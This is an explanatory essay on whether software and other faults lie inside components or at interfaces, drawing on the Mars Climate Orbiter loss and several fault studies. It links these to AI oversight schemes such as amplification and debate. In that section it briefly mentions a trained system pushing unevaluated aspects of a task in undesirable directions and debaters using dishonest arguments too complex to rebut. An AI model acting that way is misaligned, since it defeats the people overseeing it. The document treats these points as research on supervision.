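# Where errors concentrate when complex work is split into pieces and reassembled

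## How work is divided, joined and checked

People usually complete large tasks by dividing them. A software firm splits a program into modules that different programmers write, and a space agency shares a mission among contractors. Mistakes can then arise inside a piece or where one piece relies on another, and engineers have long recorded both kinds. The proportion of each now also matters to AI safety, because several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems involve breaking a system's work into parts that people can check one at a time. The loss of a NASA spacecraft in 1999 illustrates the problem and most of the terms used to describe it.

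### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to monitor Martian weather and relay radio signals for a later lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) handled navigation. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind the planet and never made contact again. Its planned closest approach was 226 kilometres above the surface. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) put the actual figure at about 57 kilometres, below the 80-kilometre minimum the spacecraft could survive.

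The cause was a number in the wrong units. The orbiter carried flywheels that picked up unwanted spin on the way to Mars, and it fired small thrusters to remove that spin. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out where the orbiter was heading. SM_FORCES wrote the values in pound-seconds, although a written specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the small errors accumulated over nine months.

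SM_FORCES and the navigation software were two *components*, or pieces of a divided task or system. The *interface* between them was everything that one relied on in the other: the file, its format, its units, and the navigators' assumption that the file followed the specification. A *fault* is a mistake in the work, here the missing conversion in the code. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that a fault causes, here the false trajectory and then the loss of the spacecraft. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus from an international body that certifies software testers, some faults cause a failure whenever the code runs, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. Counting faults can therefore lead to different conclusions about a system than counting failures.

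*Integration*, the work of joining finished components and testing them together, was weak on the orbiter. NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the SM_FORCES software from end to end. The project's checks of specific ground interfaces were also incomplete or not rigorous enough.

Format errors kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months of the flight. Engineers fixed those by April 1999, and within a week the navigators could see that something was wrong with the modelling of the thruster firings. They could not tell what it was, because their tracking data measured motion along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and most of each push was perpendicular to that line. The orbiter's software used the correct units and routinely sent velocity data to Earth that might have exposed the error, but the navigators did not know about this data until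 long after launch. They raised their concerns by e-mail instead of through the formal problem-reporting system. They consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the factor of 4.45 emerged two days later.

This fault is hard to classify. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an early public statement, described one team using English units and the other metric, which suggests a misunderstanding between equals. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023), a study of cloud computing failures, calls the orbiter's loss a classic "cross-system interaction failure", which it defines as one where neither side is faulty according to its own specification. That definition fits poorly with the investigators' finding that SM_FORCES broke an existing specification. A reviewer with only that program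 and the specification could have found the mistake.

People usually distinguish a *component fault*, which a person can understand by looking at one component alone, from an *interface fault*, which involves something outside a component that the component uses. The orbiter's fault could be either, depending on whether the interface specification counts as part of the component. Anyone who counts faults needs a rule for cases like this.

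### Three levels of testing

Software engineers generally test from small to large. *Test Levels and Test Types*, from the American certification body ASTQB, lists component testing (often called unit testing), then component integration testing, system testing and further levels. In sequential projects, a team must often meet one level's exit criteria, among other conditions, before starting the next.

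A unit test runs one component on its own, often with simple stand-ins for whatever it depends on, and compares the output with an expected answer. It is good at finding bad arithmetic and mishandled special cases, and it points to the component that needs repair. However, it can miss an error if the expected answer is wrong. SM_FORCES would have passed a unit test if the person writing it had also assumed pounds, but would have failed if the expected answer had come from the interface specification.

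Integration tests run components together and pass real data between them. Tang and colleagues describe a failure between Spark, which processes large data sets, and HDFS, which stores them. Spark requires every file it reads to have a size of zero or more, but HDFS reports a size of −1 for compressed files, so a Spark job that reads one fails even though each system behaves as its developers intended. An integration test would reveal the mismatch if it included a compressed file, but testers may not run one when the two systems belong to different projects. Tang and colleagues point out that existing integration tests mostly cover interactions within a single system, and that testing across systems takes more work because someone has to deploy all of them.

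Integration tests also find mismatches that cause visible failures more easily than those that don't. The orbiter's format errors made the file unusable, so engineers noticed and fixed them. The navigation software could still read the file with the unit error, so joining the two programs would not by itself have exposed it. To catch it, somebody needed an independent idea of what the number should be.

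System testing runs the assembled whole. For the orbiter, testers could have simulated a thruster firing of known strength, passed the data through every program in the chain, and compared the calculated trajectory with the true one. The discrepancy would have appeared whichever component caused it. But a failed system test does not show where the fault is, and a large system has far more possible conditions than anyone can test. According to ISTQB, tests can show that faults are present but cannot prove that there are none.

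A system can pass thorough tests, meet every written requirement and still be of little use to the people who asked for it. The ISTQB syllabus separates verification, which checks a system against its specified requirements, from validation, which checks it against what its users need. A *whole-output check* compares the assembled result with the original aim rather than with the specifications of its parts. It is the only kind of check that can find a mistake in the specifications.

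### Supervising AI through its parts

Developers who train an AI system need a way to tell good output from bad. Often a person demonstrates the task or judges the result, but this stops working when the task is too large or too technical for the person to judge. Designing a transit system or securing a big computer network may already be such a task. *Decomposition-based oversight* is a family of methods that address this problem by breaking the AI system's work into parts small enough for a person, or a weaker model, to check.

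The basic idea is *factored cognition*, which the research organisation Ought defines on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with 100 equally capable assistants who also get 15 minutes each, and then to imagine giving each of them 100 assistants of their own. Two layers of assistants supply about 2,500 hours of thought, although no contributor spends more than 15 minutes or needs to know the overall purpose.

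*Iterated amplification* turns this into a training method. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a question by posing subquestions to copies of a model and combining the replies. The model then learns to predict these combined answers, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The experiments covered only toy algorithmic tasks, and a fixed program divided the questions instead of a person.

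*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised form of the process. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Pace quotes Paul Christiano's original description of a person, Hugh, who can consult a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had access to the same machine. Since the imitation is perfect, any errors come from Hugh's own thinking or from how the copies divide and combine their work. HCH is therefore a useful test case for decomposition, even though nobody can build it.

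*Recursive reward modelling* divides the work of evaluation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and judging each novel would take a person too long, so assistant systems summarise the plot, track the characters and assess the prose, and the person judges the novel with their help. People train those assistants in the same way, on easier tasks.

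*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version of *debate* in which two opposing AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debate follows one line of argument out of all the possible ones, so the judge needs to settle only the narrow point where it ends. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this narrowing to the way factored cognition reaches subtasks that a person can manage.

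### One question, from split to merge

Under these schemes, the *split* divides the question into pieces, somebody directly answers each of the smallest pieces, called *leaves*, and the *merge* combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. They split the comparison into usefulness, cost and risk, and then split cost into construction, maintenance and less tangible costs such as disruption to the city.

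This example uses invented figures and covers only construction and maintenance costs. Design A costs $1.9 billion to build and $40 million a year to maintain. Design B costs $1.6 billion to build and $60 million a year to maintain. The split produces four leaves: the construction cost and lifetime maintenance cost of each design. The merge adds the two costs for each design and picks the lower total. Over thirty years, A costs $3.1 billion and B costs $3.4 billion, so A is cheaper.

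Now suppose that the subquestions did not say how long a lifetime is. The worker on A's maintenance assumes thirty years and the worker on B's assumes twenty, and both answer $1.2 billion. The merge gives $3.1 billion for A and $2.8 billion for B, so B is recommended. But A is cheaper over either lifetime. Over twenty years, for example, it costs $2.7 billion against B's $2.8 billion. A checker who looked at each leaf separately would find a reasonable assumption and correct arithmetic, and would find correct addition in the merge. The error arose in the split, which left the instructions incomplete. To find it, somebody has to compare the two maintenance answers or go back to the original question.

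A bad estimate of construction costs is a leaf error, which a checker with the right knowledge could catch. If the split left out disruption to the city, the remaining leaves could all be correct and the comparison would still be incomplete. The merge can go wrong even if every input is correct because, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, combining the answers takes value judgments about which benefits matter most and which risks are acceptable.

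### What the schemes take for granted

All of these proposals assume, to some degree, that checking the parts can stand in for checking the whole. For some problems it clearly can. Irving and colleagues consider a debate over how many prime numbers lie below some large number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving until one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range of a million, this takes about twenty rounds. The method works because the two halves cover the whole range without overlapping and because "how many primes are in this interval?" means the same thing to everyone, but the transit question has neither advantage.

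The proposals differ in how exposed they are to a bad split. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* warns that the split must cover every aspect of the task, because a system in training may push any aspect that nobody evaluates in an undesirable direction. It suggests having a second AI system look for omissions, and leaves open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. In debate, a debater can in principle attack a bad split directly, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes earlier work on dishonest arguments too long and complicated for an honest opponent to rebut simply.

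Amplification looks the most exposed to mistakes in splitting and merging, because it has no outside measure of a good answer. The goal is defined only by how the person splits questions and merges replies, so the model learns any persistent mistake in either. But the split doesn't have to be efficient or complete, as long as the combined answer is better than the one the model would give alone. The trained model can also solve the problem in some other way.

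The value of checking each piece separately depends on where the faults are. If a fraction *s* of all faults lie in splits, merges and other interfaces, and leaf checkers catch a fraction *c* of the rest and nothing else, the share that gets through is 1 − *c*(1 − *s*). When *c* is 0.9, 28 per cent of all faults survive if *s* is 0.2, and 64 per cent if *s* is 0.6. Even perfect leaf checkers would miss the fraction *s*, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on better checks of small pieces only when interface faults are rare.

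The ISTQB syllabus teaches that a small number of components usually contain most of the faults discovered, so those components deserve close examination. A component can have many faults because its own logic is difficult or because many other components depend on it. Checking it in isolation would be enough only in the first case, and standard testing advice does not settle which case is typical.

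## What counts as an interface fault

Two people can agree on every fact about a fault and still disagree about whether it belongs to a component or an interface. *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982; journal version 1984), a study of a program for planning satellite missions, illustrates this with three results that seem hard to reconcile. Interface errors were the largest class, programmers fixed nearly nine in ten of all errors by changing a single module, and about half of all errors came from wrong or misread requirements and specifications.

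### The satellite-planning program

The program had about 90,000 lines of source code, mostly in FORTRAN. Its developers had long experience with ground-support software for satellites, but this application was new to them, and its requirements kept growing and changing. They adapted many modules from older systems. Basili and Perricone analysed 370 modules, each of them a subroutine, a similar named unit or the main program, and counted 215 errors in 96 of them.

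Basili and Perricone drew their evidence from 231 forms. From August 1977 to May 1980, programmers who changed the code filled in a form describing the change and recording its type and the effort it took. The project supervisor checked and signed the forms. Basili and Perricone looked for contradictions in them but did not interview the programmers, although researchers had done so in other studies at the same laboratory. The forms start with the coding phase, so they leave out any mistakes that designers caught before coding began.

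The forms could be only as accurate as the programmers' knowledge. At first, 2 per cent of the errors appeared to come from botched repairs of earlier ones, but the review raised the figure to 6 per cent. Basili and Perricone suggest that programmers often did not know about the earlier repair, because a colleague had made it or it was several months old.

### Three results from one set of errors

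Basili and Perricone sorted the errors into five types: initialisation, control structure, interface, data and computation. An interface error involved a structure that a module used but that existed outside it. Examples were a subroutine call with a missing parameter and a wrong declaration of a COMMON segment, an area of memory that several FORTRAN modules share. Some errors fitted more than one type, so there were 222 classifications. Interface errors made up 87 of these, or 39 per cent, about twice as many as the next largest type, computation, with 43.

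Basili and Perricone counted errors differently when they studied repairs. If a programmer had typed a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign in the same formula in three modules, they counted three errors in their main count. For repairs, they merged such cases into one "conceptual" error and recorded how many modules the programmer had to change. Of 174 conceptual errors, 155 (89 per cent) needed a change in only one module. They took this as a sign that the modules did not depend on each other very much.

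Basili and Perricone relied on the person who identified each error to choose its cause from a standard list. In 48 per cent of cases, the cause was an incorrect or misinterpreted requirement or functional specification. They note that Endres had found a similar figure, 46 per cent, in operating-system software written in assembly code.

One fault can count toward all three percentages. Suppose a module calculates how much a thruster firing will change a satellite's speed, but its specification doesn't say whether the mass it receives should include fuel. A programmer writing another module wrongly leaves out the fuel. The error lies at the interface between the two modules, its cause is an incomplete specification, and the programmer can fix it by changing one line in the calling module. One added conversion in SM_FORCES would have fixed the Mars Climate Orbiter's fault just as easily.

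Programmers must have fixed at least 27 of the 87 interface errors in the satellite program by changing only one module. The 19 conceptual errors that needed changes in several modules correspond to 56 errors in the main count, and another four errors are missing from the repair data. Even if all 60 were interface errors, 27 would remain. A low number of multi-module repairs is therefore weak evidence that modules are independent, because a programmer may need to understand two modules to see what is wrong and then change only one of them.

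The choice of unit also affects the result. Errors that needed changes in several modules are 11 per cent of the conceptual errors but 27 per cent of the individual errors behind them. A class of faults can also take up a much larger share of repair time than its share of the count. Basili and Perricone looked closely at the five modules with the most errors and found that wrong or misunderstood requirements and specifications caused 16 of the 27 errors (59 per cent) but accounted for roughly 83 per cent of the repair time. The repair-time figure is a rough estimate because programmers chose among only four broad bands of effort, and these modules were an unusual group.

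### How far the 39 per cent can travel

Basili and Perricone acknowledged that they had defined their five types loosely, and warned that "another error analyst may have interpreted the categories differently". For example, a single rule decided how they classed errors in COMMON segments. A wrong declaration of this shared memory could reasonably count as an initialisation error, but they classed it as an interface error because the memory lay outside the module.

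The results also depend on the project. Basili and Perricone compared the causes of error in the satellite-planning program with those in a typical ground support program from the same organisation. Most errors in the ground support program were mistakes in the design of a single component. They attribute the difference to familiarity, because the ground support developers understood the design well, took any reused code from similar systems, and had more stable requirements, while the satellite-planning program had none of these advantages. This is only one pair of projects, but it gives some reason to expect more trouble with specifications when the work is new and its aims are still changing.

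### Four ways to locate a fault

Much of the confusion goes away if people who count faults keep four questions apart.

| Question | Answer for the satellite-planning program | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the fault lie? | At an interface in 39% of classifications | What a checker needs to see |
| Where do programmers fix it? | In one module for 89% of conceptual errors | How many components a repair will disturb |
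| What caused it? | Requirements or specifications in 48% of cases | How to prevent similar faults |
| At which stage does somebody find it? | Basili and Perricone give only the year; 121 of the 215 errors date from 1978 | Which checks let it through |

For anyone checking work piece by piece, the location of the fault matters most, but the 39 per cent is only a rough guide to what they would miss. Component checks could catch some of the interface errors. A reviewer with a module and a written list of the parameters it must pass can see that one is missing, and many modern compilers automatically reject a call that omits one. Component checks could also miss some errors of the other four types. If a programmer correctly implements a wrong formula from the specification, Basili and Perricone's scheme counts this as a computation error, but a reviewer who compares the module with its specification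 will find nothing wrong.

The figure for causes has a similar problem, because it combines wrong specifications with misread ones. A reviewer who has the specification can catch a misreading, but catching a wrong specification requires checking the whole output.

### Shares and rates

Even if every fault is classified correctly, we need to know how much of the work is at interfaces to tell whether faults concentrate there. The *relative fault rate* of a class is its share of the faults divided by its share of the work, and a value above 1 means that faults concentrate in that class. If interfaces made up 10 per cent of the work on the satellite program, a 39 per cent share of faults would give a relative fault rate of 3.9. If they made up 60 per cent, the rate would be 0.65, and interfaces would be less prone to faults than the rest of the program.

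Studies seldom report the share of work done at interfaces, and Basili and Perricone don't either. They had some information about the labour for each phase of the project, but it was not specific enough to use. The right measure of work is also unclear. A subroutine call may take one line of code, but a programmer may spend an hour reading a colleague's module to get that line right. Interfaces would then have a high relative fault rate when work is measured in lines of code and a lower one when it is measured in hours.

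The sizes of the modules provide some indirect evidence. Modules with up to 50 executable lines had 16 errors per thousand lines, while those with more than 200 had 6.4. This surprised Basili and Perricone, because the larger modules were more complex. They thought the most plausible explanation was that interface errors were spread evenly across modules, whatever their length, which raises the rate per line in short ones. If so, dividing the same program into more modules would produce more interface errors.

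However, they also suggest that programmers may have taken more care over large modules, or that many errors in them remained undetected because testers had not yet tried all the paths through them. The comparison also has little data on the largest modules, since only three of the 370 had more than 200 executable lines.

### How earlier checks change the share

The interface share also depends on when the counting starts. In a hypothetical project, programmers make 100 component faults and 40 interface faults, so interface faults are 29 per cent of the total. Reviewers and unit testers then check each component separately, removing 70 per cent of the component faults but only 10 per cent of the interface faults. This leaves 30 component faults and 36 interface faults. Without any new faults, the interface share has risen to 55 per cent before the components are joined.

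The share keeps changing after that. Suppose integration testers find 6 of the remaining component faults and 27 of the remaining interface faults, and users find the rest.

| Faults counted | Component | Interface | Interface share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults that programmers make | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| Found in component checks | 70 | 4 | 5% |
| Present when integration begins | 30 | 36 | 55% |
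| Found in integration tests | 6 | 27 | 82% |
| Left for users | 24 | 9 | 27% |

An analyst with only the unit testers' log would conclude that interface faults hardly exist, while one with only the integration testers' log would conclude that almost all faults occur at interfaces, even though both logs are accurate. Real records have the same limitation, because the faults in test reports, such as those behind the AT&T studies, have passed different checks from the faults in reports of incidents between running cloud systems.

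The useful share depends on the decision. A manager planning integration tests needs the share present when integration begins, which is 55 per cent in this example. Someone deciding whether to rely on component checks at all needs the 29 per cent, which is *s* in the earlier formula for surviving faults, 1 − *c*(1 − *s*). With *c* at 0.7, the formula predicts that 50 per cent of faults will survive the component checks, close to the true 47 per cent. Using 55 per cent for *s* would give 68 per cent, because it would count the effect of the component checks twice.

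Calculating the original number of faults from a late count requires knowing what share of each kind the earlier checks missed. Dividing the 36 interface faults by 0.9 and the 30 component faults by 0.3 gives the original 40 and 100, but a list of the faults that got through does not include those shares.

### Faults found at integration or later

The best-known figures on late discovery of faults come from arguments for better modelling and testing. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a US defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, have repeatedly used one pair, including in a 2012 framework for improving software reliability. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009) states that current processes allow 70 per cent of faults to enter early in development, and that engineers catch 80 per cent of them only during integration testing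 or later. The paper uses these figures to argue that aircraft makers should combine and analyse computer models of their systems before building the parts.

The same two numbers appear in NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study by the research organisation RTI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In one of its tables, 70 per cent of errors arise in requirements and architectural design, and 80 per cent of all errors come to light at integration or later. But NIST labels this table an example, though it says the resulting curve of error discovery has the same shape as curves that earlier researchers had published. Feiler and colleagues attach three references to their figures, so the numbers may come from NIST's example or from an older source that both used.

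NIST also collected its own figures from vendors of design software for car and aircraft makers and from companies that make routers and switches for financial networks. These figures look quite different from those in the example.

| | NIST's example | Design-software vendors | Router and switch makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that arise in requirements (in the example, also in architectural design) | 70% | 16% | 30% |
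| Errors that come to light at integration or later | 80% | 55% | 52% |
| Share of the early errors that come to light at integration or later | 80% | 17% | 47% |

The bottom row matters because Feiler and colleagues' "80% of them" could mean 80 per cent of all faults or only of the early ones. Both readings give 80 per cent in NIST's example, but in the survey of design-software vendors, engineers found most of the early errors before integration.

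These surveys are weak evidence too. The design-software figures rest on four completed interviews at three vendors. Most firms that gave no data had never tracked where their errors arose or came to light, and almost all declined to guess when NIST's researchers asked for estimates. The surveys can support little more than the more modest claim NIST used in its press release, that people find "over half" of errors later in development or after sale. SAVI, the aerospace programme that Feiler and colleagues wrote about, likewise states on its website only that integration and testing expose the majority of errors.

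Claims about the cost of repairs vary just as widely. Feiler and colleagues say that a late repair costs at least 16 times as much as an early one. In NIST's surveys, engineers at design-software vendors needed about 5 times as long to fix a requirements error after release as during the requirements stage. At router and switch makers, they needed about 15 times as long. *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, a conference paper on faults in computer chips, criticizes charts of such costs because they rarely define the cost of a repair or show when the faults were introduced.

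Better figures on when errors are made and found would still not show how many are interface faults. At the design-software vendors, 45 per cent of all errors were found during integration, but programmers had made nine-tenths of those during coding and unit testing. Some were probably wrong calls to other modules, and others may have been ordinary slips that unit testers missed. Someone has to examine each fault to decide which kind it was.

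## Fault records from large software projects

Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist studied a large real-time system, one that has to respond to events within set time limits, and classed 68 per cent of its faults as interface faults. They reported early results in 1985 and completed the analysis in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1987). In a later, more detailed survey at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Perry and Carol Stieg used the same definition and classed 49 per cent of faults as interface faults.

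The two percentages are hard to compare because the later one covers only design and coding faults. But Perry and Stieg published enough detail for readers to redo their count, and sorting the faults slightly differently changes the result a lot.

### One release of an AT&T system

Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, studied a system of more than a million lines of C that ran on multiple machines in multiple locations. They chose one release of an established product whose releases each contained about 15 to 20 per cent new code. Different organisations within the project wrote the requirements, developed the software and tested the whole system. Between three and fifteen colleagues formally reviewed each design, three to five reviewed the code, and developers ran unit tests before integration.

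The project tracked faults only from the testing phases onwards, so the 49 per cent is a share of the faults that reached testing, not of all the faults programmers made.

The first of the survey's two parts covered every "modification request", the form on which testers and others reported a problem. Requirements, design and coding accounted for 34 per cent of the requests, and faulty tests or test equipment for another 25 per cent. Another 16 per cent involved no fault, because the person reporting the problem had misunderstood an interface or what the software was meant to do. Perry and Stieg blame much of this on informal and out-of-date documentation. These misunderstandings took up people's time, but they do not appear in the interface share.

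The second part examined the design and coding faults, which made up 29 per cent of all requests. The person responsible for each request when it closed picked one of 22 fault types, an underlying cause and the best means of prevention, and said how hard the fault had been to reproduce and to fix. About 68 per cent of the questionnaires came back, and Perry and Stieg discarded the 6 per cent of responses in which people had little confidence in their answers.

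Nobody could check the rest of the responses, because management insisted that they be voluntary and anonymous and did not allow manual checks. People also answered from memory, one to nine months after fixing the fault. The order of the list of fault types may also have influenced their answers. Perry and Stieg worried that people might have chosen a general type near the top for faults that fitted a more specific type further down. "Internal functionality", the most common type by a wide margin, was fifth on the list, while "unexpected dependencies" was twentieth. If the order did matter, it may have lowered the recorded share of interface faults.

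Perry also had a stake in the answer. He was developing the Inscape Environment, a set of tools for managing interfaces, and a main purpose of the survey was to show that such tools matter. Still, the new figure was less favourable to Inscape than the old one.

### Redoing the count

Perry and Stieg decided which faults were interface faults after the survey, without having asked respondents, and they classified whole types rather than individual faults. They assigned six types to implementation: internal functionality, low-level logic, design or code complexity, language pitfalls, performance and "other". They counted the remaining sixteen as interface faults, and described the division as rough.

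Some of those sixteen types don't obviously involve an interface. A programmer can mishandle an exception, forget to release memory or choose a poor data structure without touching anything outside one module. A stricter count would include only the nine types whose descriptions refer to another part of the system or to somebody else's changes. These include interface complexity, unexpected dependencies and the misuse of "primitives", the basic operations that a program builds on. Together, the nine types account for 36 per cent of the faults.

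| Fault types | Share of faults | Share of fixing effort | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface complexity, unexpected dependencies, change coordination, concurrent work, external functionality, misused primitives, unsupported primitives, unknown interactions, protocol | 36.4% | 40.7% | 6.2 |
| Race conditions, error handling, dynamic data use, resource allocation, static data design, dynamic data design, trouble with the change-management system | 12.8% | 15.5% | 6.7 |
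| Internal functionality, low-level logic, design or code complexity, language pitfalls, performance, other | 50.8% | 43.8% | 4.8 |

The published 49 per cent is the sum of the first two rows. Race conditions are the hardest to classify of the seven doubtful types. They arise when two processes use shared data in the wrong order, and whether that happens inside a component depends on where someone draws its boundary. Including them raises the strict count to 41 per cent.

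The count of interface faults could also be too low. The questionnaire described internal functionality as a problem "within the module or subsystem", and a subsystem can contain many modules, so a mismatch between two modules of the same subsystem could have been counted as an implementation fault. Respondents also thought that formal interface specifications would have been the best way to prevent some of the implementation faults. Those make up about 2 per cent of all faults, and counting them as interface faults would raise the interface share from 49 to 51 per cent. The correction could be larger, since each respondent could name only one means of prevention.

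The range of 36 to 51 per cent is wide, but even at the low end, perfect checks of isolated components would miss more than a third of the faults that reached testing. At least about half of the faults lay inside a component and had survived design reviews, code reviews and unit tests, so better component checks would have been worthwhile on this project too.

### What the interface faults cost

Perry and Stieg estimated fixing effort from the time band each fault's owner had chosen. They counted a fix that took less than a day as 1 day, one to five days as 3, six to thirty days as 15, and anything longer as 30. By this estimate, interface faults took 56 per cent of the total effort. The average interface fault took about 6.3 days to fix, and the average implementation fault about 4.8.

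Part of this gap comes from mistakes that were quick to fix and have no counterpart among the interface types. Language pitfalls, such as typing "=" for "==" in C, took an average of 2.4 days, and low-level logic faults took 2.5. Without these two types, the average for implementation faults rises to 5.4 days. The slowest common type, design or code complexity, was also an implementation type and took 9 days. Unexpected dependencies took 7.9 days and interface complexity 6.1. With the stricter definition of an interface fault, the ratio falls to about 1.2. So interface faults took longer to fix on this project, but the difference is smaller than the differences among types within each group.

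The two groups took about the same effort to find. Owners could reproduce 78 per cent of the unexpected dependencies at will, compared with 74 per cent of the internal-functionality faults and only 12 per cent of the race conditions. This is encouraging for integration testing, because it suggests that a mismatch between two parts often shows up every time they run together. However, the question covered only faults that somebody had already noticed and reported, so it excluded mismatches that produced plausible results and went unnoticed, as the unit error on the Mars Climate Orbiter did.

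Perry and Stieg also found that about 18 per cent of the faults were easy or only moderately hard to reproduce but took six days or more to fix, so the saying "once you have found the problem, it is easy to fix it" was poor guidance.

### Causes and prevention

Perry and Stieg report from their survey that 79.6 per cent of the faults caused by incomplete or omitted requirements were interface faults. This result looks especially important for work that people divide up. They conclude that missing information tends to produce interface faults, while ambiguous information tends to produce implementation faults.

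The figure of 79.6 per cent for the interface share of faults caused by omitted requirements appears to be a miscalculation. Perry and Stieg also published a table showing how many faults of each type had each cause. In it, omitted requirements caused 5.4 per cent of all faults. Implementation faults make up 2.4 percentage points of that (1.3 for internal functionality, 0.8 for "other" and 0.3 for low-level logic). The remaining 3.0 points are interface faults, so the interface share is 56 per cent. Counting the internal-functionality faults as interface faults raises it to 79.6 per cent. For every other cause, the published split agrees with the detailed table to within about a percentage point.

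The correction nearly eliminates the contrast between missing and ambiguous information. Interface faults make up 49 per cent of all faults, 52 per cent of those that respondents traced to missing requirements or design, and 47 per cent of those they traced to ambiguous requirements or design.

Time pressure is more clearly linked to interface faults. Programmers admitted submitting some changes "under duress", usually because of the schedule, even though they knew the changes were wrong. These changes caused 7 per cent of all faults, and 63 per cent of the faults they caused were interface faults. A quarter were unexpected dependencies. Perhaps programmers in a hurry still make the module work but don't search for everything else that relies on it.

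Incomplete or omitted design was the largest named cause, accounting for 25 per cent of the faults. Lack of knowledge followed with 18 per cent. On the questionnaire, this answer applied only when a programmer had needed information without realising it. Both causes led to almost equal numbers of interface and implementation faults, so giving programmers better information should reduce both kinds.

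The answers on prevention separate interface faults from implementation faults better. Of the faults for which respondents recommended formal interface specifications, 74 per cent were interface faults. Of those for which they recommended stricter enforcement of code-inspection guidelines and automatic code analysis, 67 per cent were implementation faults. This fits the idea that checks of individual components mainly catch component faults.

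But respondents chose formal interface specifications as the solution for only about 11 per cent of the interface faults. They chose application walk-throughs, which are informal discussions of how the system's processes and data affect one another, for about 24 per cent. Perry and Stieg suggest that this preference may partly reflect an American bias against formal methods. They also point out that respondents tended to recommend formal methods for the faults that took longest to fix.

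*Where Do Most Software Flaws Come From?* (Perry, 2010), a chapter in a book on the evidence behind software engineering, reports the same AT&T survey as the 1992 paper, so the two are not independent evidence on interface faults.

### Faults that endanger spacecraft

A fault share counts every fault equally, whether it delays a telephone release or destroys a spacecraft. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 387 errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, NASA missions to the outer planets. She classified 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

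Lutz traced each error back through three stages. She first identified the fault in the program, then the human mistake behind it, and then the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake more likely. She sorted the safety-related faults into four main kinds:

- In a behavioural fault, the software has a function but performs it incorrectly.
- In an operating fault, the software omits a necessary operation.
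- In a conditional fault, a limit or condition usually has the wrong value.
- In an interface fault, the software interacts incorrectly with another component of the system.

Behavioural faults were the largest kind, making up 52 per cent of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo. Interface faults must have made up less than the remaining 48 and 53 per cent, which also included operating and conditional faults. Lutz still considered interfaces a major source of safety-related errors, and her first recommendation to developers was to focus on the interfaces between the software and the rest of the system.

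Some of the operating faults also concern data passed between components. The omitted operation was often a check that incoming data were reasonable. A reviewer may notice that such a check is missing, and a programmer can add it inside one module, but deciding which values are reasonable requires knowledge of the component that sends the data. Lutz does not class these as interface faults, though many might count as such if faults were classified by what someone needs to know to check for them.

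The mistakes behind the interface faults overwhelmingly involved poor communication between a development team and other people, often systems engineers, and seldom poor communication within a team. The underlying weaknesses included undocumented hardware behaviour and interface specifications that people had not written down or passed on. The main mistake behind the other three kinds of fault was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of these cases the requirement was missing altogether.

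Lutz also concluded that safety-related errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often came from the design phase. Conditional faults were particularly dangerous, since 73 per cent of them were safety-related. A wrong limit inside one component could therefore be as serious as an interface fault, and if the limit came from the requirements, a reviewer who compared the code with them would have approved it.

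Lutz advised dividing responsibility among teams without dividing communication in the same way. She recommended informal contact between teams and wanted developers and testers to hear about every change in the requirements, because a change that seems to concern one component often affects others later.

### Requirements that emerge in testing

Ten years later, Lutz returned to missing requirements with Mikulski, a colleague at JPL. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* compares 326 reports of unexpected behaviour from integration and system testing of NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers with the 189 most critical post-launch reports from seven spacecraft, including the Mars Climate Orbiter. Lutz and Mikulski classified every report separately and then resolved their differences, a check that the AT&T survey lacked.

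In 65 of the test reports (20 per cent) and 25 of the flight reports (13 per cent), engineers either discovered a new requirement or found that somebody had misunderstood an existing one. During testing, new requirements came most often from subtle dependencies between software components, or between software and hardware. For example, engineers learned during one test that a component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement. Reviewers could not have checked the code against that rule, because nobody had yet stated it.

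After launch, the new requirements came mainly from rare events and failing hardware. A damaged solar panel on one spacecraft could not unfold correctly, so engineers added a software function to compensate. An integration test on the ground would have exposed this need only if someone had thought to simulate the damage.

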